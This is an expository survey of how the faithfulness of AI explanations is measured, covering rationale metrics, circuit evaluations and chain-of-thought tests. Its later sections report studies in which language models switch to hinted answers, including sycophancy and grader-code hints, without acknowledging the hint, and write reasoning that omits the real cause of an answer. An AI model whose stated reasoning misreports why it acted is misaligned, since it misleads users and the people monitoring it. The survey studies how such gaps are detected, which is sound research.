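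Tests of rationales also differ in which claim about the rationale they check. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's score when the rationale is removed, checks whether the rationale includes all the words the model needed. Sufficiency, the fall when only the rationale is kept, checks whether it includes enough for the model to reach its answer.

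Suppose a review contains two interchangeable words of praise, A and B, and an intensifier, C, that has an effect only when A or B is present. The model's score for "positive" is 0.1 with neither A nor B, 0.5 with at least one of them, and 0.9 with at least one of them plus C. The full review therefore scores 0.9.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
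|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| {C} | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| {A, B} | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Among single words, {A} is best by sufficiency and {C} is best by comprehensiveness. Word A supports a fairly positive score by itself, but removing it makes no difference because B remains. The intensifier, C, has no effect alone, but the full score depends on it. The two metrics still disagree when two words are allowed, since {A, C} is then best by sufficiency and {A, B} by comprehensiveness. Shapley values would not settle the choice either, because A, B and C would each get about 0.27.

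There is no measurement error here and nothing hidden about the model. We know its score for every combination of words, and the tests still disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove the same point with four features, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a test of heat-maps called infidelity. They construct three heat-maps of one output, and each test ranks a different one as the most faithful. (How often tests disagree in practice is a separate question.)

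### The parts of a faithfulness specification

Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by a faithfulness specification, which has three parts:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which the model runs;
- the assessment, which is a rule for how far the model's response to each altered input counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number, usually by taking their average.

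In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e of the model's score s on an input x is

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ],

where ω is a comparison drawn from a chosen distribution, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation.

In the infidelity test, for example, the comparison changes the input x by a random amount I, to x − I. A heat-map with scores φ₁, …, φₙ predicts that the model's output will fall by φ₁I₁ + … + φₙIₙ. The assessment is minus the squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so higher is better. The aggregation is the average over many random changes.

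Shanklin and colleagues also restrict what counts as a specification. The choice of comparisons must not depend on the model's scores on them. The only information about the model that the assessment may use is its scores on the original and altered inputs. The aggregate must not fall when a single numerical assessment improves, and the explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment.

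They then rewrite eight published tests in this form so that each rewritten test ranks all explanations exactly as the original does. The tests fall into three families.

| Family and test | Change to the input | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Correspondence** | | |
| Infidelity | random changes | the scores predict the change in output |
| Faithfulness correlation | replace random sets of features | larger total scores go with larger falls |
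| **Dependence** | | |
| Comprehensiveness | remove the rationale | the output falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | disturb the top features, adding more at each step | the output falls quickly |
| Prediction gap on important features | add noise to the top features | the output changes in either direction |
| **Retained support and invariance** | | |
| Sufficiency | keep only the rationale | the output stays high |
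| Insertion | restore the top pixels to a blurred picture, step by step | the output rises quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | add noise to the other features | the output hardly changes |

All the tests use an average except faithfulness correlation, which uses a correlation. Some of the differences between tests are small. For example, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve differ only in which comparisons they make. The families of tests differ more, because each is based on a different interpretation of what the explanation means.

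### Accuracy needs a definite claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, which researchers have completed in different ways. All eight tests share the idea that an explanation is faithful if what it says about the model's behaviour is correct, but they measure different quantities. The disagreement is therefore unlike disagreement about fairness, where people have rival ideas of the thing they are measuring. It also differs from a case where two thermometers in the same room give different readings, because a better instrument would not resolve it.

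Their argument for this, which does not depend on the eight tests, is that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and we can judge accuracy only against a definite claim. A rationale or a heat-map alone does not supply one. A rationale can mean that the output depends on the selected words or that those words are enough to produce it. A heat-map can be read as predicting how much the output will change, ranking the features, or only picking out the top few. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which of these it means. Once we have chosen, the verdict is objective. In the example, it is true that the score depends on C and false that C is enough.

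The argument from definite claims is convincing and would also apply to circuits or replacement models. "This circuit is faithful" could mean that it gives the same outputs as the model or that it takes the same steps. The conclusion that researchers share one idea of faithfulness is weaker, because it partly follows from the choice of tests. Shanklin and colleagues consider only heat-maps and rationales, and only tests that alter the input and measure the model's score. This leaves out interchange interventions and tests that retrain the model. They acknowledge that someone might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, which would be a rival idea of faithfulness rather than another way to complete the same one. The dispute between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness looks like such a disagreement, and their framework does not address it.

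### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues use the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit to show how a setting can narrow the choice of target. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal. According to the official interpretation, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Federal regulators confirmed in 2022 that this covers complex algorithms. They withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the underlying rules remain.

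Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons a notice gives. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this ranking as a specification, which compares the predicted risk after replacing different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A notice does well if the risk falls most when the replaced group includes many of the factors the notice names.

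By law, a notice may name only factors that the lender actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. A lender therefore could not name x₂ from the earlier example, even though x₂ has an observational Shapley value of 0.4.

The law's official interpretation describes two methods with different reference profiles. One compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. The law therefore supports the first reference but doesn't require it, and lenders may use other methods altogether. Shanklin and colleagues give two further reasons to prefer the first reference. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this reference, but its published illustration uses a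 favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

The law does not settle how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds), but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Shapley values split the joint effect equally:

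| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that listed two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the unnamed factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

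Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit, as with words A and B in the review. The Shapley ranking avoids this and also avoids counting a joint effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses it must explain why dividing responsibility should matter more here than helping applicants find consequential problems.

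### The danger of a flattering target

If developers can choose the target for a claim of faithfulness, they can pick one that their explanation is sure to meet. For example, a developer could report comprehensiveness if their method selects C, or sufficiency if it selects A.

A small choice within a single test can decide which method wins. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three heat-map methods on handwritten digits by disturbing the highest-scoring pixels first, where a lower result is better. When the pixels were replaced with random noise, the plain gradient came first with 20.2 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came last with 25.2. When they were blurred, LRP came first with 19.3 and the gradient scored 23.0. Researchers commonly use both settings, so a reader would have no reason to suspect either result. Keeping the test the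 same does not prevent manipulation either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) raised comprehensiveness on film reviews by 0.59 on average without changing the model's predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews.

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking methods across many settings instead of one. This makes sense for noise and blurring, two ways of removing the same information. It would not help with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the method with the best average over both might not be the best for either claim.

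Shanklin and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but their account implies that a developer must justify the target as well as name it. They recognise three kinds of reasons for choosing a target. Explanatory reasons come from the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, institutional reasons from the rules that apply, and normative reasons from the purposes the explanation serves. None of these allows a developer to choose a target because it makes their own method look good. In the credit case, all three kinds favour a reference close to the passing score, so a lender who chose a distant one because it produced more convenient reasons would have little justification.

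This reply works only where the reasons settle the choice. They conflict over interacting factors, so a lender could defend either ranking and pick the one that suits it. The ban on choosing comparisons by looking at the model's scores also doesn't stop a developer from running all eight tests and reporting the best result. Developers could prevent this by publishing the specification and its justification before they run the test. Publishing the specification afterwards is less effective but still useful, because a regulator who knows how a lender divides joint effects can recalculate the ranking another way and see whether heavy use of credit should have been on the notice.

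## What a degree of faithfulness measures

Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. This figure is a ratio of two average logit differences, so it doesn't mean that the circuit favoured the right name in 87% of sentences or that it contains 87% of the mechanism. To judge whether 87% is a good score, we have to know which errors went into it and how the researchers combined them.

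### The size of the errors

Causal abstraction is exact when matching interventions on the network and the simple model always have matching effects. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) made it a matter of degree by measuring how far apart the effects are. Their running example is a climate model of El Niño, in which one variable summarises the winds at many places in the Pacific and another summarises the sea temperatures. The error is the distance between two summaries of the temperatures after a change in the winds. To get the first, we work out the effect of the change on every local temperature and then summarise the result. To get the second, we summarise the changed winds and use the simple model to predict the summary of the temperatures.

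In the worst-case form, the overall distance is

d = max over interventions and inputs of distance(translated result of the detailed system, result of the simple model).

The simple model is an *α-approximate abstraction* if d is at most α. Setting α = 0 gives back exact abstraction.

The expected form replaces the maximum over inputs with an average, weighted by how likely each input is, but still takes the worst intervention. Another version also averages over the ways of carrying out an intervention. For example, we could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan would hardly ever do this, so it should get little weight. For people who worry only about serious errors, Beckers and colleagues also define a version that measures the probability of an error of at least β.

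Geiger and colleagues generalize this. Researchers choose a way to compare two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the comparisons into one number. In one of their examples, a simple model that adds only multiples of ten approximates ordinary addition. To compare the two, we round the inputs and the true sum down to multiples of ten. For 27 + 35, the true sum of 62 becomes 60, but the simple model adds 20 and 30 and gets 50. It is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and otherwise it is right. The average error is therefore 4.5, the worst error is 10, and the simple model is right 55% of the time.

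The measure of distance is also a choice, which Beckers and colleagues leave open because it depends on the application. A researcher uninterested in one of the variables can give errors in it a weight of zero.

### The share of successful swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the version of this recipe that researchers often use for neural networks. It compares only outputs, counts each comparison as right or wrong, and takes the average:

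IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ N(b, s) = H(b, s) ].

Here D is a set of pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N(b, s) is the network's output for b after we replace some of its internal values with those it computes for s, and H(b, s) is the simple model's output after the matching swap. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

We can calculate this for the small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its neurons e and f together hold the result of a XOR b. One of them is 1 when a and b differ, and both are 0 when a and b are equal. Suppose someone claims that e alone holds the result. Take a base input where f is 1 and both XORs are true, and a source input where a and b are equal. After the swap, the simple model's output is false. But e is 0 for both inputs, so the network still outputs 1 after e is swapped.

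The table gives the accuracy over all 256 pairs of inputs, counting any positive output as true. The last row is for a neuron that has no effect on anything.

| Where the explanation locates a XOR b | All 256 pairs | The 64 pairs where the output should change |
|---|---|---|
| e and f | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| e alone | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| a neuron with no effect | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The useless neuron scores 0.75 because most swaps should not change the output. In half of the pairs, c XOR d is false for the base, so the output should be false whatever happens to a XOR b. In half of the rest, a XOR b has the same value for the base and the source. An accuracy of 0.81 is therefore only slightly better than the score of an entirely false explanation. A reader can't tell this from the 0.81 alone, and a different choice of pairs could move the score for the same claim to 0.50.

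### Average against worst group

Suppose we test two explanations of a bank's network on 1,000 applications, which fall into 100 kinds with ten applications each. Explanation A agrees with the network on 990 applications and disagrees on all ten from people with no credit history. Explanation B agrees on 900 and disagrees on one application of every kind.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
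| Average agreement | 99% | 90% |
| Agreement on the worst kind | 0% | 90% |

A is more faithful on average, and B is more faithful when each is judged by its worst group. The worst-case distance over single applications is the same for both, because each is wrong about at least one application. The average also depends on who applies. If people with no credit history made up more than a tenth of the applicants, A's average would fall below B's.

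Jacovi and Goldberg suggest giving a separate degree of faithfulness for each region of inputs, which would favour A if the bad region is known. The bank could then use A for everyone with a credit history and look for another explanation for the rest. B's score is 90% everywhere, so nobody can tell which applicants it is wrong about. But if A's bad region isn't known, a person with no credit history gets a false explanation with a 99% score.

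Regional degrees also depend on how we draw the regions. If we sorted the applications into groups of ten by postcode, A's failures might fall in ten different groups. A's worst group would then score 90%, and B's worst group could not score higher than that.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. For each task they ran a million combinations of a prompt and a corrupted prompt and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. Lower is better.

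| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Continuing a description of Python code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Here the circuits rank in the same order by average and by worst case, so the reversal in the bank example does not always occur. The indirect-object circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in these sentences. They could have predicted the year circuit's worst cases, and the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's in all ten. The test was harsher than usual because a corrupted prompt could involve a different object and place from the original.

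Differences between regions can be much larger than this. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits on prompts that list which object is in which box and leave the model to name the object in one of them. In one Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of those pairs.

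A good score in every region doesn't show that one explanation covers them all. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit using a mixture of box questions and additions. The circuit they found scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition, at least as well as circuits found on each task separately. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit seems to have succeeded by mixing parts of both. It shared 55% of its connections with only the box circuit, 15% with only the addition circuit and 28% with both, while 2% were in neither.

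### Saying less to be right more often

If 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation might be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried to replace such a figure with a more precise claim in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested claims about what each layer stores, such as the sum of the first two numbers. Up to layer 4, the model still stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added all three. Between those layers, every informative claim was only partly accurate.

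One claim was perfectly accurate in every layer, namely that the layer holds everything needed for the final total. Pîslar and colleagues call this claim trivial, because it is silent about the steps in between. They therefore measure an explanation's *strength* as well as its faithfulness:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial claim) / (all inputs).

The procedure sets a minimum interchange intervention accuracy, then assigns as many inputs as possible to informative claims that meet that minimum. Different inputs can be assigned different claims, so the combined explanation might be that the model adds the first two numbers early for some inputs and keeps them separate for others.

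They also trained the model on 64 logical expressions built from "not", "and" and "or". When they required perfect accuracy, no single claim covered more than about half of the expressions, but some combinations covered 75% and one covered 88%. When they required an accuracy of only 0.8, every claim, single or combined, covered all 64, so that threshold was too low to distinguish the explanations.

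Saying that an explanation is always right about 88% of inputs and doesn't cover the rest is clearer than calling it "88% faithful". But the procedure selects those inputs because swaps between them succeed, so they may have nothing recognisable in common, and we may not be able to tell in advance whether a new input belongs to the group. Strength also measures how many inputs an explanation covers, not how detailed it is, so a claim about one stored number can score as high as a full account of the calculation.

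### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% also depends on how they switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The original test replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages, at the word positions where the circuit did not use them. Miller and colleagues found that:

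- replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially;
- using values from one other prompt instead of an average lowered it;
- replacing values at every word position also lowered it.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version that replaced connections at specific positions had a median score well over 100%. This is awkward because Miller and colleagues think that version most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model.

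The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If we average first, the circuit scores 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, it scores (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. Miller and colleagues were also concerned by how much the percentages varied between prompts, but Wu and colleagues later judged this variation largely benign, because it mostly comes from prompts where the model's logit difference, the denominator, is small.

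Changing the type of ablation can change what we are testing. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model whose program they knew. The model reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of a given length. If we replace the connection's values with those from another text, the positions survive and the model still works, so the connection seems unnecessary. If we replace the values with zeros, the positions are lost and the connection turns out to be essential. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

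Similarly, replacing values with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the part of GPT-2 that predicts that a name comes next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves that prediction in place and tests only the choice between names.

Later researchers have mostly responded by testing more than one replacement method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a set of attention heads fixed and measures how much their apparent effect depends on the replacement, without assuming that one circuit is right for every method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends averages by arguing that unnatural values should hurt a circuit much more often than they help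 it, so the test is unlikely to make the explanation look better than it is. This is plausible in general, but the scores above 100% show that switching off the rest of a model can also exaggerate a circuit's effect.

### How the threshold changes the comparison

The choice of threshold can decide which of two models looks simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small that were further trained on the same data, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack slightly alters the numbers that represent the input words to worsen the model's predictions, and the model learns to resist it. Both versions chose the right name in more than 99% of indirect-object sentences.

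Elimadi then ranked the model's 32,491 connections by importance and counted how many the circuit needed to reach each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, at 80% and 85% the two circuits are the same size, and at 95% the ordinary model's circuit is eight times as large. The result at high thresholds is fairly reliable, because it held for all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks and for another pair trained on different text. The result at 70% is not reliable, because in that other pair the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit.

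Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit, which removes the conflict at 70%. But 85% is a convention, and Rai and colleagues give 80% as the usual minimum. The curves behind the table can also cross a threshold more than once. The adversarially trained model's circuit scored 0.97 with 2,000 connections but 0.92 with 4,000, so it reached 95% and then fell below it. Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, so a count of 1,000 means the true crossing lies somewhere between 512 and 1,000.

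### No common scale

The figure 0.87 appears twice in Elimadi's results for the ordinary model. It is the faithfulness of the circuit with 1,000 connections, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It is also the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where a perfect score would be about 10.4. Other measures differ in more than their maximum:

| Measure | Perfect score | Score of a useless explanation |
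|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's effect that a circuit keeps | 1 | about 0, but it can be negative |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 1 | depends on the pairs (0.75 for the XOR network) |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | no fixed value |
| Worst-case distance α | 0 | depends on the units of the output |

Measures with the same name can also differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence as "faithfulness", so a perfect circuit scores 0, while Arora and colleagues use the share of the effect, so a perfect circuit scores 1.

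Average agreement and agreement on the worst group can't be converted into each other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit can, so it matters which one we use. Conversion is possible only if two measures always rank explanations in the same order, and these two rank the two explanations of the bank's network in opposite orders.

A score is easier to interpret when compared with a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 of its circuits ranked above their random sets. This test rules out a useless explanation, but it is easy to pass and doesn't show how much better than random a circuit has to be to count as faithful.

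How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what people will use it for. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, and a simple model meant to explain the bank's network predicts 27% for an applicant. If the simple model's worst-case error is 5 percentage points, the network's own prediction is at least 22%, so the bank is certain to refuse the applicant, as the simple model implies. Any worst-case error below 7 points would be good enough here, but if the simple model predicted 21%, the error would have to be below 1 point.

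An average error of 5 points does not support such a conclusion, because as many as 71% of applicants could still have errors of 7 points or more. The average may be enough for the bank to estimate how many people it will refuse next year, if next year's applicants resemble the ones in the test. But the worst-case error is rarely available for a large network, since a search for bad cases can only show that the worst error is at least as large as the largest one found. For most explanations of language models, then, people have to choose a threshold for an average even when the decision concerns a single case.

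## Whether tests of faithfulness agree with one another

A threshold for faithfulness means little if the same explanation would pass on one reasonable test and fail on another. If faithfulness is a single property, tests of it should mostly agree. When they disagree, they may be measuring different properties that are all called faithfulness, or measuring one property badly.

A low correlation between two tests fits either reading, because random error also lowers correlations. A test's *reliability* is the correlation between its results and its own results when researchers run it again. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, and their errors are unrelated, then

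observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂).

Two tests of the same property, each with a reliability of 0.5, will therefore have a correlation of only 0.5. To choose between the readings, we have to look at which cases the tests disagree about, not only how often they disagree.

### Tests of heat-maps

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, to tests of heat-maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that the heat-map tests did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey add that the method one test ranked highest was often the one another ranked lowest. Chan and colleagues (2022) instead counted how often each test scored a faithful explanation higher than a random one. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a wildly incorrect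 heat-map that outscored leading methods on some tests.

In a larger comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 heat-map methods on eight datasets and four models that read documents such as forms and receipts. The area over the perturbation curve, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency ranked the methods in similar orders. Shanklin and colleagues proved that tests like these can rank two explanations of one output in opposite orders, but this apparently matters less when researchers compare whole methods over many documents.

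Two other tests, infidelity and monotonicity, had no correlation with the rest. Monotonicity checks whether the model's score rises steadily as features are restored in order of importance. Saifullah and colleagues call both tests unreliable, partly because they barely distinguished between the 13 methods. The lack of correlation looks like a result of bad measurement, since a test that gives every method about the same score can't agree with other tests about which methods are better.

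But infidelity did better in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which introduced a test that builds a predictor from the heat-maps and tries it on new data. The test's rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with infidelity's and 0.45 with those of another test, called faithfulness correlation. The two studies applied infidelity to different models and may have altered the inputs differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that input-altering tests are sensitive to the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and which class's score researchers measure.

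### Three targets for a chain of thought

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a candle can burn on the Moon. It writes "A flame needs oxygen, and the Moon has no air" and then answers "no". Researchers have tested the faithfulness of such reasoning against at least three targets.

The test with the Stanford professor's remark, or *hint test*, checks whether the text mentions a cause known to have changed the answer.

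Another test is whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced all of that reasoning with dots and had the model answer again. Under this *filler test*, the reasoning is unfaithful if the answer stays the same, because the model did not need it.

A test can also check whether a text matches what the model's parameters (its weights) store. Tutek and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forget one reasoning step, such as "a flame needs oxygen", while keeping its other behaviour mostly unchanged, then repeated the question without any reasoning text. If the answer changes, the model was presumably using that knowledge. The text passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. This *unlearning test* can examine only what the text contains, so it cannot reveal that a text left out the professor.

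A model that has already learned about flames and the Moon might answer "no" whether it is given its written reasoning or a row of dots. That reasoning would fail the filler test but could still pass the unlearning test, and both results would be correct.

Zaman and Srivastava ran all three tests on the same texts. Among texts that had failed the hint test, more than 20% passed the filler test in many settings, and up to 60% did for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The unlearning test applied only where the model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning, and at least half of the Llama model's texts passed it in those cases. A small Gemma model showed the opposite pattern, with more passes on the filler test and fewer on the unlearning test.

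These results show that the tests can disagree, but not how well they agree overall, because Zaman and Srivastava examined only texts that had failed the hint test. If texts that mention the hint pass the filler test at the same rate, the two tests are unrelated, and if they pass more often, the tests partly agree. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was also poor at detecting them. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the analysis on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

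They also measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the text. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt x and a reasoning text c. If x_h is the prompt with the hint and c_h is the text the model writes for it, then on average

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect is measured by putting the text written under the hint into a prompt that has no hint. With the professor's hint, the effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models and all three sets of questions, even though the texts did not mention the professor. So a text can help produce an answer while omitting the reason the model wrote that text. This explains the disagreement between tests here without assuming that any of them is in error, which favours the view that they measure different properties.

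### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Tests with the same target can also disagree. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), with between 7 billion and 1 trillion weights. Each question came with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Young used three classifiers to decide whether its text acknowledged the hint:

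- A list of 38 keyword patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the texts.
- The same patterns, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the texts where no pattern matched, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The voting panel could only add to the keyword matches, so its higher total is no surprise. The gap between the panel and Claude is more interesting because it depends heavily on the type of hint. (Young's keyword rates by type of hint average about 82%, which doesn't match the 74.4% total, so the table omits them.)

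| Type of hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a person suggests the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency: the model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata: data attached to the question contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethical: the answer comes from information the model shouldn't have | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader: code for marking the answers reveals it | 80.6% | 77.7% |

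For sycophancy hints, the panel and Claude agreed on 56.5% of the texts. Given how often each found an acknowledgement, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06,

where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreement was also almost entirely in one direction. The panel alone found an acknowledgement in 883 texts, and Claude alone found one in two. Random mistakes in applying a shared standard would have fallen on both sides, so the classifiers must have used different standards.

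The pattern differs for the grader hints, where the two rates are only 2.9 percentage points apart but the classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 texts, 313 in one direction and 230 in the other. A split this balanced looks more like error in applying one standard than a difference in standards. Two tests can therefore report nearly the same average while disagreeing on about a fifth of the cases.

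Young traces the sycophancy gap to texts in which the model mentions the professor's suggestion of B, works through the problem, and concludes that the analysis also leads to B. The keyword patterns count this as acknowledging the hint. Claude often did not, because the text presents the analysis, not the professor, as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's is the better test of accuracy. The model had given another answer before it saw the hint, so a text that credits only the analysis is probably wrong about why the model chose B. The keyword reading suits someone who only wants to know whether a person monitoring the model could notice the hint. Neither classifier can establish that the model relied on the hint, because both use only the text, and the evidence for reliance is the change in the answer.

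The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.16 to 0.90.

### Three figures for DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. For the same model, Young got 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude. The studies used different prompts, versions of the model and instructions for the classifier, so the gap doesn't show that the model became more faithful or that one of the figures is a mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, adds that the questions and the wording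 of the hints also differed. Chen, Benton and colleagues used a Claude Sonnet model as the classifier too, so using a similar classifier is not enough to make results comparable. Young also describes the 39% in one place as a rate for sycophancy hints and elsewhere as a general rate. Only a general rate would be comparable to Young's totals, which cover all five types of hint.

Researchers must also choose which text to check, because reasoning models write a long passage of thinking before the answer that users normally read. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found hint-related keywords in 87.8% of thinking texts and 32.8% of answers across the models it studied. A company could truthfully report the rate for either text, but only the rate for answers describes what most users see.

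### Training a model to pass one test

If two tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. They sampled several reasoning texts for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model to write texts more like the highest-scoring one. One version of the training also taught it to avoid texts like the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained model's texts with the other tests.

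*Parametric* tests, such as the unlearning test, alter the model's weights, while *contextual* tests mostly alter the text. Sun and colleagues trained on the filler test and three others, which cut the text short, insert a mistake, or paraphrase the beginning. If the text is faithful, the answer should change after every alteration except the paraphrase, which keeps the meaning.

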